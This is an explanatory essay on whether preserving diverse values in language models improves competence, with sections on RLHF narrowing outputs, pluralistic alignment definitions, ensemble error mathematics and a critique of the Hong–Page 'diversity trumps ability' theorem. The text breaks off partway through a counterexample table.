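# Does preserving diverse values inside a model improve its competence?

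## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Alignment research tries to get artificial intelligence (AI) systems to behave as people intend. Pluralistic alignment is a branch of this research that aims to build systems able to represent many human values and viewpoints. Many arguments for it concern fairness, since people who disagree about politics, religion or manners all use the same few systems. Some writers also argue that training a model towards one narrow set of values makes it worse at solving problems. They reason that people who see the world differently notice different things, and that a model that keeps those differences can draw on all of them. This argument depends on several claims about what training does to a model and how disagreement helps to solve problems, and each claim needs its own evidence.

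### How a model comes to contain many viewpoints

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Developers make one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, until it predicts well across a huge collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum posts. Researchers call the result a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate what prediction requires: a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and some representation of each participant's aims, opinions and way of writing to continue a quarrel on a web forum. They call these learned characters "personas".

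Suppose someone asks a model whether admitting more immigrants would raise or lower a country's public support for welfare spending, and by how much. A base model has learnt from authors who welcome immigration and authors who oppose it, and it can continue an article by either. In that sense it contains many viewpoints, and the preceding text determines which appears.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. They usually fine-tune it on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

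Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how far this can narrow a model's answers. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the probabilities the model had before. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to its only rival, then at the optimum

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β),

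where π_ref(y) is the probability of y before RLHF. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the raters' preference to the 10th power or higher. Take two answers that start out equally likely, with 80% of raters preferring one of them. At β = 0.1 the odds in its favour become (0.8/0.2)^10, or about a million to one. A real training run may stop short of this optimum, but the pull is strong.

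Measurements on older models mostly show the same pattern. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) asked models questions from a multinational opinion survey before and after post-training, and calculated how far the distribution of answers was from the public's (zero means identical). For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the American public and from 0.40 to 0.55 for the Japanese public. GPT-3's distance barely changed on the survey and fell on a personality questionnaire, though Sorensen and colleagues doubted that their two GPT-3 versions were a true before-and-after pair. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models handle opposing arguments, cites further survey studies in which RLHF concentrated the probability on a few answers.

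A model that gives narrower answers after post-training may still retain other viewpoints. Marks and colleagues cite research on models' internal workings in which the features that represent concepts mostly carry over from the base model to the post-trained one. They think post-training mainly selects and refines one persona, the assistant, from a repertoire that remains, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that, for most of the models it examined, the variety of arguments attached to a given value was only slightly lower after alignment, or about the same. A post-trained model may therefore express a narrow range of viewpoints by default but retain a wider one, and a test of the claim has to establish which of these ranges has shrunk.

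### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues also supplied the definitions that most of the field has adopted, which distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a perspective the user requests, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A *distributionally pluralistic* model is as likely to give each answer as a random member of a chosen population is.

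None of these definitions requires a model to be right more often. An Overton-pluralistic model asked for the welfare forecast could list every respectable prediction without favouring the correct one. A steerable model would faithfully reproduce the forecast of whichever school it was steered towards, even if that school was mistaken. If 70% of the population expected the wrong outcome, a model that matched the population would forecast it 70% of the time. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, lists later systems with the same aim, which summarise, select or blend the views of different communities. It credits them with showing that developers can build plural outputs, which is separate from achieving higher scores on checkable tasks.

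Sorensen and colleagues do make one argument that touches on ability, that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. They cite work by Hélène Landemore and Scott Page. Page co-authored the much-disputed theorem that diverse groups can outperform groups of the most able individuals. But the argument is about deliberation by the people who read the model's answers, and a model might help a committee think better without forecasting any better itself. Sorensen and colleagues also allow that there may be "less of a need for pluralism" where a single correct objective exists, which is where competence is easiest to measure.

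### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

The strongest form of the claim concerns two copies of one base model. Developers post-train one copy towards a single set of values and the other to keep the differing values of the people whose text it learnt from. The claim is that the second copy will score higher on tasks whose answers can be checked without relying on anyone's values.

Published statements tend to assert only parts of this claim. Slocum and colleagues come close to the whole claim when they write that "diversity loss can harm both capabilities and representation", but they support the two halves with different examples. For representation, they imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, where 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split between three other policies. For capabilities, they imagine a hard geometry problem. Raters favour classical construction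 over coordinates, 60 to 40, but only coordinates solve the problem, so a model after RLHF may try construction every time and fail. The same arithmetic reduces diversity in both examples, but only the geometry problem has a right answer, and raters who prefer different techniques need not differ in their values.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the stronger claim that intelligence has always come from the interaction of distinct perspectives, and they point to reasoning models that appear to debate with themselves. Different *values* enter the essay only later, where the concern is restraining power. There they argue that governments should run AI systems committed to transparency, equity or due process to check the systems of companies and of other branches of government.

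Other writers do not separate values from methods. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) groups beliefs, values and interpretive frameworks together as "perspectives". It also cites Hong and Page's theorem to support the general benefits of cognitive diversity, although that theorem concerns agents who agree on what a good solution is and search for it differently. A later opinion paper from the same group contains perhaps the most direct version of the claim. According to Grimmett's University of Southern California news article, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, the group wants developers to put more of the world's diversity into training data, partly to improve chatbots' reasoning. *Model Plurality*, a position paper, more tentatively suggests that building variety into every stage of development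 "may" yield less biased and more robust models.

A related political claim has entered American policy. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on the ground that ideology built into models can distort the accuracy of their output. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, replied that the order would make AI less reliable. Both sides expect imposed values to reduce accuracy, but they disagree about who is imposing them. Neither position implies that a model with many value systems would be more accurate than one with no slant.

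Dhingra (2026) presents the clearest opposing view in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, arguing that the value of variation in a model's answers depends on the task. Variation is welcome in brainstorming and in representing a population, but on factual questions it counts as error. A model that gives several capitals for France is wrong some of the time. Dhingra extends this to reasoning, where reliable behaviour avoids divergence in the steps as well as in the conclusion. This conflicts with Slocum and colleagues, whose geometry example depends on attempts that diverge. The conflict is smaller if the attempts are considered separately from the final answer. A user who wants one forecast gains nothing from five conflicting ones, but a system might still produce five internally and return something better than any of them. Slocum and colleagues also found that quality fell when they pushed diversity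 too far, and they suspect that much of the disagreement among raters (37% in the data they used) is noise that training should suppress.

### The chain of links

Writers use "diversity" for four different things, which the welfare forecast can illustrate. Two analysts differ in *values* if one thinks immigration is good for a country and the other thinks it is bad. They differ in *perspective*, or how they approach the problem, if one compares countries and the other follows each country over time. They make different *errors* if one forecast is too high and the other too low. Their *outputs* differ if their reports read differently, which can happen even when one model answers the same question twice. Any of these can vary without the others. For example, political opponents can run the same regression and get the same number. Analysts can also disagree about method while sharing the same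 politics.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project that collected many values but ended up with one way of representing the problem. Residents proposed 634 concepts for judging images of public spaces. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, and majority voting then turned people's judgements into simple choices between pairs of images.

For diverse values to raise competence, four things have to happen in turn:

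1. Different values lead to different perspectives on the problem.
2. Different perspectives lead to different errors, or to different candidate solutions.
3. Some procedure combines the results or selects among them.
4. The combined or selected answer scores higher than a single-value model's answer would have.

Testing whether different values lead to different perspectives requires experiments that vary only the values and keep the question and the data the same. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed such an experiment on whether immigration affects support for social programmes. The 158 researchers, in 71 teams, said beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and then all worked from the same data. Teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it raises support, and teams against it tended to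 find the reverse. Five choices of research design accounted for about two-thirds of the difference, which would be good evidence that values change methods. However, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the result to a coding error that effectively dropped 80 data points from four teams, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the error was corrected. The human evidence that different values lead to different perspectives is therefore weak.

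The evidence from AI is stronger, though it concerns something slightly different. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents, which write and run their own analysis code, the same survey data and a short statement of belief either for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The opposing groups began with nearly identical results and drifted apart. When a simple statistical model showed immigration lowering support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent treated that as a finding. A pro-immigration agent attributed essentially the same numbers to differences between countries and changed perspective, in the required sense, by comparing each country with itself over time.

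However, Miao and colleagues assigned a prior belief about what is true, which is not a value. In another of their tests, the belief was about whether coffee is healthy. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) also found a smaller effect in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible shifted their conclusions modestly, while telling them to look for support shifted their conclusions a great deal. Agents told to look for support also did worse work, and an automated auditor rejected more than half of their analyses, compared with 21% to 23% of the others.

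Testing whether different perspectives lead to different errors requires questions with known answers and a record of which approach failed on which question. In one such test, Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, which made "no effect" the correct answer. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, and their errors differed in a direction one could predict from the beliefs assigned to them.

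Whether anyone can use such differences depends on how the answers are combined or selected. Averaging helps only to the extent that the errors offset each other. Selecting the best answer requires a way to recognise it, and the same experiment suggests this is difficult. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the agents' reports, at similar rates for both sides of each question, and most of the human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. Someone reading the reports would therefore often have no grounds for choosing between two opposed forecasts. Selection is easier in mathematics and programming, because a checker can test a proof or a program at once, while a policy forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known.

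The last step requires comparing the plural system's scores with those of a single-value model that gets as many attempts. This comparison is needed because, on the shuffled data, the average of a pro-immigration and an anti-immigration estimate might land near zero, but so might the estimate of one analyst with no stake in the matter. Showing that post-training lowers scores, a loss researchers call the alignment tax, would not be enough, since training can damage a skill for reasons unrelated to values. The test also needs a third system whose members share one set of values and differ only in method. Without it, a gain from varied methods would look like a gain from varied values.

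## When does combining predictors that disagree reduce error?

Suppose several analysts forecast how public support for welfare spending will change, and someone averages their forecasts. Machine-learning researchers call this an ensemble, meaning a group of predictors with a rule that combines their outputs into one. Given how the analysts' errors differ, we can calculate how much error the rule removes, and so when combining the forecasts gives a better answer. The calculation is the same whether the analysts disagree because of their values, their methods or luck, so it can't show whether different values lead to different errors.

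### Why an average beats its average member

The central result is an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived for neural networks, though it holds for any predictors of a number. Let y be the true value, qᵢ the prediction of member i, and q̄ the average prediction. Each member's error has two parts, its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

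qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y) + (q̄ − y)².

Now take the average over all members. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)².

The squared error of the average prediction equals the average squared error of the individual predictors minus the spread of their predictions around that average prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby called this spread "ambiguity", and the identity is now called the ambiguity decomposition.

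If the true value is 10 and three analysts forecast 8, 11 and 14, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their average forecast is 11, and the spread around it is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The squared error of the average forecast is the average squared error minus the spread, or 7 − 6 = 1. Three analysts who all forecast 11 do just as well, since 1 − 0 = 1. The first group's spread is larger, but its average squared error is higher by the same amount.

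Because the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average squared error, but it can be larger than the best member's. If three analysts forecast 10, 10 and 13 and the true value is 10, two of them are exactly right, while the average is 11 and has a squared error of 1. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), some of the best single networks nearly matched or even beat the full ensemble. The guarantee is therefore mainly useful to people who don't know in advance which member is best.

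Anyone can compute the spread without knowing the truth. Since the combined prediction's squared error can't be negative, the identity implies that the members' average squared error must be at least as large as their spread. Wide disagreement therefore proves that the members are, on average, far from the truth, but they can also agree closely and all be wrong.

Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that networks in an ensemble should disagree, as long as their individual errors do not rise. Their experiment suggests that this condition is hard to meet. They trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples, and withheld a different set of examples from each network to make them disagree more, which also gave each network less to learn from. The ensemble's error was the same when they withheld 40 examples from each network as when they withheld none. In other set-ups, the error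 sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

### What shared errors cost

The identity describes a set of forecasts after the fact. To estimate in advance how much averaging will help, one needs to know how far the members' errors move together. Suppose there are m predictors with no systematic lean in either direction. Each has variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, where 1 means that their errors rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated. The variance of the average combines m variances with m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ²:

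[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m.

Only the second term shrinks as the number of members grows. With σ² = 1 and ten members, the variance is 0.82 when ρ = 0.8 and 0.28 when ρ = 0.2. Just two predictors with ρ = 0.2 have a variance of 0.6, which is lower than any number of predictors can achieve with ρ = 0.8, because their variance never falls below 0.8.

Leaving a member out can even reduce error. When Krogh and Vedelsby worked out the best weight for each network in an average, they found that a member could be so inaccurate, or so similar to the rest, that its best weight was zero. A system that gives every viewpoint some weight for the sake of inclusion may be fairer, but its weights aren't chosen to minimize error.

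The variance formula leaves out systematic bias. A bias that all the members share carries over in full to the average, but opposite biases can cancel, which is the most favourable case for diverse values. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs about immigration, and the agents leaned in opposite directions. If the true value is 0 and the two groups' forecasts centre on +2 and −2, their average centres on 0.

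However, this works only if the camps err in opposite directions by similar amounts, which political opposition doesn't guarantee. If their forecasts centre 2 and 6 above the truth, the average forecast centres 4 above it. Its squared error is 16, which is better than the mean of the two camps' squared errors (20) but much worse than the first camp's (4).

### Majority votes

Many answers can't be averaged, such as whether a proof is valid or which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. The usual way to combine such answers is a majority vote. If three voters are each right with probability 0.6 and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, which is higher than a single voter's 0.6. If each voter is right with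 probability only 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the majority is right less often than a single voter.

Independence matters as much as accuracy. Imagine ten yes-or-no questions and three voters who each get six right:

- If they are right on the same six questions, the majority gets six.
- If exactly two of them are right on each of nine questions, the majority gets nine.
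- If all three are right on four questions and only one is right on each of the other six, the majority gets four.

In the last case the voters disagree on six questions, and the lone dissenter is right every time, so majority voting gets all six wrong. Someone who could recognise a correct answer would score ten out of ten from the same votes.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) connects this to a distinction Brown and Kuncheva drew between "good" and "bad" diversity. Dissent is good when the majority is right, because the dissenter's mistake doesn't change the result, and bad when the majority is wrong, because the vote discards a correct answer. The votes alone don't show whether the majority is right.

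Wood and colleagues proved that, whatever rule combines the members' answers, the gap between their average error and the ensemble's error depends on the correct answer under 0/1 loss, which scores an answer as simply right or wrong. Under squared error, the gap from averaging equals the spread of the predictions, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Measuring a group's disagreement can therefore show exactly how much averaging its numerical forecasts will improve on the average member, but not whether voting will improve on it at all.

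### Bias, variance and diversity

The main result of Wood and colleagues extends the 1994 identity to many other ways of scoring predictions. It uses two standard terms. Imagine training the same kind of predictor many times, on different samples of data. Its bias is the error that remains in its typical prediction, and its variance is how much its predictions move from one run to the next. Apart from noise that no predictor can remove,

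expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity,

where the loss is the ensemble's and diversity is the members' expected spread around the combined prediction.

The equation holds exactly for a family of scores called Bregman divergences, which includes squared error, the Poisson loss used for counts, the Itakura–Saito loss and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the most useful here because developers train language models to minimise it. For each word, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word.

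The equation holds only when the combining rule matches the score. The matching rule is the ordinary average for squared error and the normalised geometric mean for cross-entropy. The normalised geometric mean multiplies the m members' probabilities for each outcome, takes the m-th root and rescales the results to sum to one. If two members give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97, this rule yields about 0.897, while the ordinary average yields 0.835. On cross-entropy, the ordinary average still never has a higher loss than the members' average loss, but the size of the gain depends on which answer is correct.

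Wood and colleagues argue against maximizing diversity just because it has a minus sign in the decomposition. More diversity lowers the loss only while bias and variance stay fixed, and few interventions other than adding more members of the same kind leave them fixed. When Wood and colleagues added decision trees to an ensemble, average bias and variance stayed level, and diversity accounted for the whole improvement. When they instead kept the number of trees at ten and made each one deeper, all three terms changed, and diversity predicted much less accurately how far the ensemble outperformed its average member (an r² of about 0.59, against 0.99 or more when only the number of trees changed).

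Their test with handwritten digits also showed this. Ensembles of small networks were more diverse than ensembles of networks five times as wide, but less accurate, because the individual networks were so much weaker. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning (2026)*, a survey, also warns that changes meant to increase diversity often shift bias and variance.

The theory also implies a limit on how much diversity can reduce error. If all the members are of the same kind, diversity can't exceed their average variance. Combining them can remove errors caused by chance differences between training runs, but not the bias they share. The ensemble's bias can fall below the members' average only if the members have different systematic tendencies. Opposing values might produce such tendencies, but so might different methods among members with the same values.

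### Training networks to disagree

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it is worth giving up some accuracy for more disagreement. Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers on four datasets. Most ensembles had four networks of identical design. Networks in such ensembles normally differ only by chance, for example in their random starting weights. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised disagreement, and tried four versions of it. The effect depended on the size of the networks.

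| Change to training | Ensembles of small networks | Ensembles of large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward disagreement | Improved 73% of 86 | Worsened 61% of 134; no significant change in another 29% |
| Penalise disagreement | Worsened 56% of 82 | As good or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy fell from 71.49% with ordinary training to 70.16% under the strongest reward for disagreement.

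Abe and colleagues attributed the difference between small and large networks to predictions that are already confident and correct, which make up most of a large network's output. If four networks each give the right label a probability of 99%, they can disagree more only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. To encourage disagreement only on mistakes, we would have to know in advance where the mistakes will be. Abe and colleagues found that a standard ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which the added disagreement was greatest. Small networks make more hesitant and mistaken predictions, so there are more predictions that disagreement can improve.

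Rewarding disagreement did not cause the same harm when networks predicted numbers. It could help large networks, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Encouraging disagreement among capable predictors is therefore more likely to help with a forecast of welfare support than with a question such as the capital of France.

One way to add disagreement without losing accuracy is to combine networks of different designs that perform equally well. To test how much this helps, Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 trained networks. At a given level of member accuracy, ensembles that mixed designs did slightly better than those with a single design. But diversity helped less than member accuracy did, since the best ensembles generally contained the most accurate networks, which disagreed very little.

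### Results from language models

Those results describe image classifiers much smaller than current language models. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024), by some of the same researchers, later offered a theory for part of the pattern. It studies a simplified neural network in which only the last layer learns. It proves that if each network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. A finite ensemble comes close to a single network with the same total number of weights. In this setting, the members disagree because each is limited in size, and one larger network removes the same error.

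Language models have since provided an exception when training text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens (words or fragments of words) and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. From fitted curves, they estimated that enlarging a single well-tuned model without limit would bring the loss down to 3.43, while combining more and more models of 300 million parameters each would bring it down to 3.34. An ensemble of just three already achieved a loss below 3.43.

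Kim and colleagues then adjusted the members' training to suit a large ensemble, and the limit fell to 3.27. The best members had gone over the text more times, with less restraint on their weights, than the best stand-alone model. They were also more overfitted, having learnt more of the accidental detail of their training text. Accepting members that were worse on their own improved the ensemble here, unlike in the image experiments. The difference may be because Kim and colleagues let each model fit the data in its own way, while Abe and colleagues pushed the networks' outputs apart directly.

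To explain the gain, Kim and colleagues point to theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li. In many datasets, any one of several features is enough to classify most examples, but using all of them works best. A single training run tends to settle on one feature, and independent runs settle on different ones. If that is right, the ensemble's members differ in perspective, meaning how they represent a problem, even though their training differs only in the random seed.

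Other work on scarce data agrees. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found that four combined models beat one model of twice the width by 0.16 nats per token, at equal computing cost. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.16 means giving the correct next token about 17% more probability on average.) For the squared error of an ensemble of E simplified models, they derived

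shared error + (one member's error − shared error)/E,

which has the same form as the formula for correlated predictors. At the critical size that they analysed, where each model has as many trainable weights as there are examples, the part that differs between members keeps growing late in training. Averaging suppresses that part, but it can't touch errors that all the members took from the same data. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, likewise report that enlarging a model speeds up overfitting, whereas adding ensemble members usually reduces it.

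Ensembles have a less clear advantage when developers are not reusing a small body of text many times. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared ensembles with single larger models at equal budgets, across several model families. Most of the ensembles had higher loss than the larger model. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, because disagreement between ensemble members fell more slowly than the error that combining can't remove. According to the paper's fitted curves for public models, members ten times as large have roughly 63% to 76% as much disagreement. On specialised material such as chess games and musical notation, some ensembles overtook the larger model.

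Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also rewarded disagreement during training, as Abe and colleagues had. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual members got worse, which largely cancelled the gain from the extra disagreement. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks (2026)* describes how to encourage useful diversity in individual members as an open problem. It also cites a study from the same year in which training each member better helped more than adding members.

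### When one model gives one answer

The claim that diverse values make a model more competent is usually about a single model, but the mathematics of ensembles applies to a single model only if several conditions hold.

Disagreement reduces error only when several predictions are combined. A single forecast has no spread, so there is nothing to subtract from its error. Learning from many authors does not by itself change this. Suppose a model has learned the forecasts 8, 11 and 14 and picks one at random for each answer. If the truth is 10, its expected squared error is 7, which is the average of the three forecasts' squared errors. Averaging the forecasts first would give 11, with a squared error of only 1. A distributionally pluralistic model answers like the model that picks at random, so it represents its chosen population faithfully but gets none of the benefit of averaging. To get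 that benefit, the model would have to combine the forecasts before it answers, or a user would have to collect several answers and combine them.

The predictors also have to make different errors, which is difficult when they use the same weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model? (2026)* examines a method that packs several members into one network by making small adjustments to shared weights. In a test, its four members almost never disagreed. Sharing fewer weights helps, as in *NeuroTrails (2025)*, where members share a network's early layers but have separate later ones. In the most accurate version, members disagreed on 14.6% of test cases, close to the 15.4% for fully separate networks. Members with more separate layers disagreed more, up to 16.0%, but those versions were less accurate.

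A shared training history has a similar effect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained language models that started as a single model and branched partway through training. Their fitted curve implies that branching at the halfway point loses about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent models would have, and branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. Two copies of one base model, post-trained towards different values, share all of their pretraining, so their errors will probably be strongly correlated. The figures may overstate the problem, though, because the branches saw the same remaining data in different orders. Training on opposed values would give the copies different data, which might make them disagree more.

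The combining rule must also suit the type of answer. Numbers can be averaged and verdicts can be put to a vote, but two essays cannot be averaged. Model merging averages the models' weights rather than their outputs, so the guarantees for averaged outputs do not apply to it.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate others, can give a single model most of an ensemble's benefit. Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size. Diversity may not explain all of this, since a model trained to imitate just one other model of its own size also improved. Still, the result weakens the argument for preserving diversity inside a model, because the eight models' disagreement was useful in producing something to imitate, and the distilled model then needed to make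 only a single prediction. The eight models differed only in their random seeds, so models with different values would add to this benefit only if their errors differed more usefully than those from different seeds already do.

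## Did Hong and Page prove that diversity beats ability?

Averages and votes combine finished answers, but people can also take turns on a problem, each continuing where the last got stuck. An engineer who has run out of ways to improve an engine might hand the design to a colleague, who sees a change the first hadn't considered. Hong and Page (2004) modelled this process mathematically in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* and concluded that "diversity trumps ability". In his book *The Difference* (2007), Page wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

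Hong and Page's theorem is correct if one condition is added, but it proves much less than "diversity beats ability." It compares a group that contains every kind of solver it needs with a group of copies of a single solver, and the first group wins.

### The model

Let X be a finite set of possible solutions, such as designs for a petrol engine, and let V(x) be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good solution x is. Exactly one solution, x*, has the top value of 1. A solver is a function φ: if the search starts at x, that solver ends up at φ(x). Hong and Page assumed the following:

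- All solvers judge solutions by the same V.
- No solver ever makes things worse: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x.
- Searching again adds nothing: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- Every solver sometimes fails: for each φ there is some x with φ(x) ≠ x*. They call this "difficulty".
- Someone can always move on: for each x other than x* there is some φ with φ(x) ≠ x. They call this "diversity".
- One solver is uniquely best, meaning that it has the highest average result, Σ ν(x)V(φ(x)), where ν(x) is the probability that a search starts at x.

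The solvers share V, so they always agree about which of two designs is better and differ only in how they search. They may represent the problem differently or use different rules for moving from one solution to the next, and φ covers both.

A group in this model stops only at a solution that no member can improve. For example, the members could take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a paper on systems of several language models, describes the theorem as needing an "effective aggregation mechanism" that Hong and Page left unspecified. They did, however, specify where a group may stop, and that condition is demanding. Since no move may lower V, the members must always be able to tell a better solution from a worse one. The AI reviewer in Miao and colleagues' experiment could not have done this, since it passed most reports on both sides.

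### A four-solution example

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that satisfies all the assumptions. It has four solutions and three solvers, and a search is equally likely to start at any solution. Each entry under a solver is the solution where its search ends.

| Start | Value | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
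| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average result | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

The best solver, φ₁, gets stuck at b whenever it starts at a or b. If φ₂ then takes over, it moves from b to c, and φ₁ can move from c to d. All three solvers together therefore reach d from any start, as do φ₁ and φ₂ without φ₃, so the average result is 1 in both cases. A thousand copies of φ₁ would still average 3/4, because they would all get stuck at b.

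The two weaker solvers, φ₂ and φ₃, together outperform the best one, φ₁, when judged by the average value of the result, which is the standard in Hong and Page's theorem. Starting from a, φ₃ moves to b and φ₂ moves on to c, where both are stuck. They also end at c if they start at b or c. Their average result is (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1)/4 = 13/16, which is higher than φ₁'s 3/4. By this standard, Romaniega is wrong to remark that a group without φ₁ cannot outperform φ₁ here.

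The remark is right if only the optimum counts. The two weaker solvers never reach d unless they start there, while φ₁ also reaches it from c. Romaniega uses this standard in his simplest version of the theorem, where a group is better if it solves the problem from some starting point where the best solver fails. His version closest to the original compares averages, as Hong and Page did. The choice of standard changes which side counts as more competent. The weaker pair beats φ₁ by 13/16 to 3/4 on a test that gives credit for partial progress, but loses by 1/4 to 1/2 on one that counts only perfect answers.

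### How the proof works

Hong and Page draw solvers at random from the available types, and the same type can be drawn any number of times. They form two groups of N₁ solvers each. The first consists of N₁ random draws. For the second, they make a separate, larger number of draws, N, and keep the N₁ solvers with the best individual averages.

The first step shows that a large enough random group always finds the optimum. Let m be the probability of drawing the rarest type. At any solution other than x*, at least one type can move on, so the chance that a randomly drawn solver is stuck there is at most 1 − m. The chance that all N₁ are stuck there is at most (1 − m)^N₁. There are |X| − 1 solutions where this could happen, so, as Hong and Page calculate, the chance that the group has any shared sticking point is at most

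(|X| − 1)(1 − m)^N₁.

If the three types in the four-solution example are equally likely, this bound is 3 × (2/3)^N₁, or about 5% for ten draws and less than 0.1% for twenty. The bound shrinks fast enough that its sum over all group sizes is finite. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability one, the random group has no shared sticking point beyond some size.

The second step shows that the group of the best solvers ends up as copies of a single type. As N grows, the share of draws that produce the uniquely best type approaches that type's probability. Eventually there are more than N₁ copies of it, so the N₁ best solvers are all of that type. Repeating the same search adds nothing, so the group does exactly as well as one of them alone, and by assumption that one sometimes fails.

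To finish the proof, Hong and Page choose N₁ large enough for the random group to beat the best solver, then choose N large enough for the other group to consist entirely of copies of that solver. Both numbers depend on how the random draws turn out. The theorem guarantees only that suitable numbers exist, so a random group of 10 or 20 could still lose.

Abigail Thompson illustrates the argument with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Each face stands for one of six types of solver, and type 1 is the best. Picking a random group of 50 solvers is like throwing the die 50 times. The chance that any face fails to appear is less than 0.07%, so the group almost certainly contains all six types. In 10,000 throws, type 1 will come up about 1,667 times, so the best 50 solvers will all be copies of type 1. A group with all six types always finds the optimum, but a group of only type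 1 sometimes doesn't.

### The missing condition

Thompson, a mathematician, also showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. Their diversity assumption requires only that someone can move to a *different* solution, not a better one. In her counterexample, solutions b and c have the same value, so moving from one to the other is not an improvement.

| Start | Value | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
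|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | d | c | b |
| b | 2 | b | c | b |
| c | 2 | c | c | b |
| d | 3 | d | d | d |

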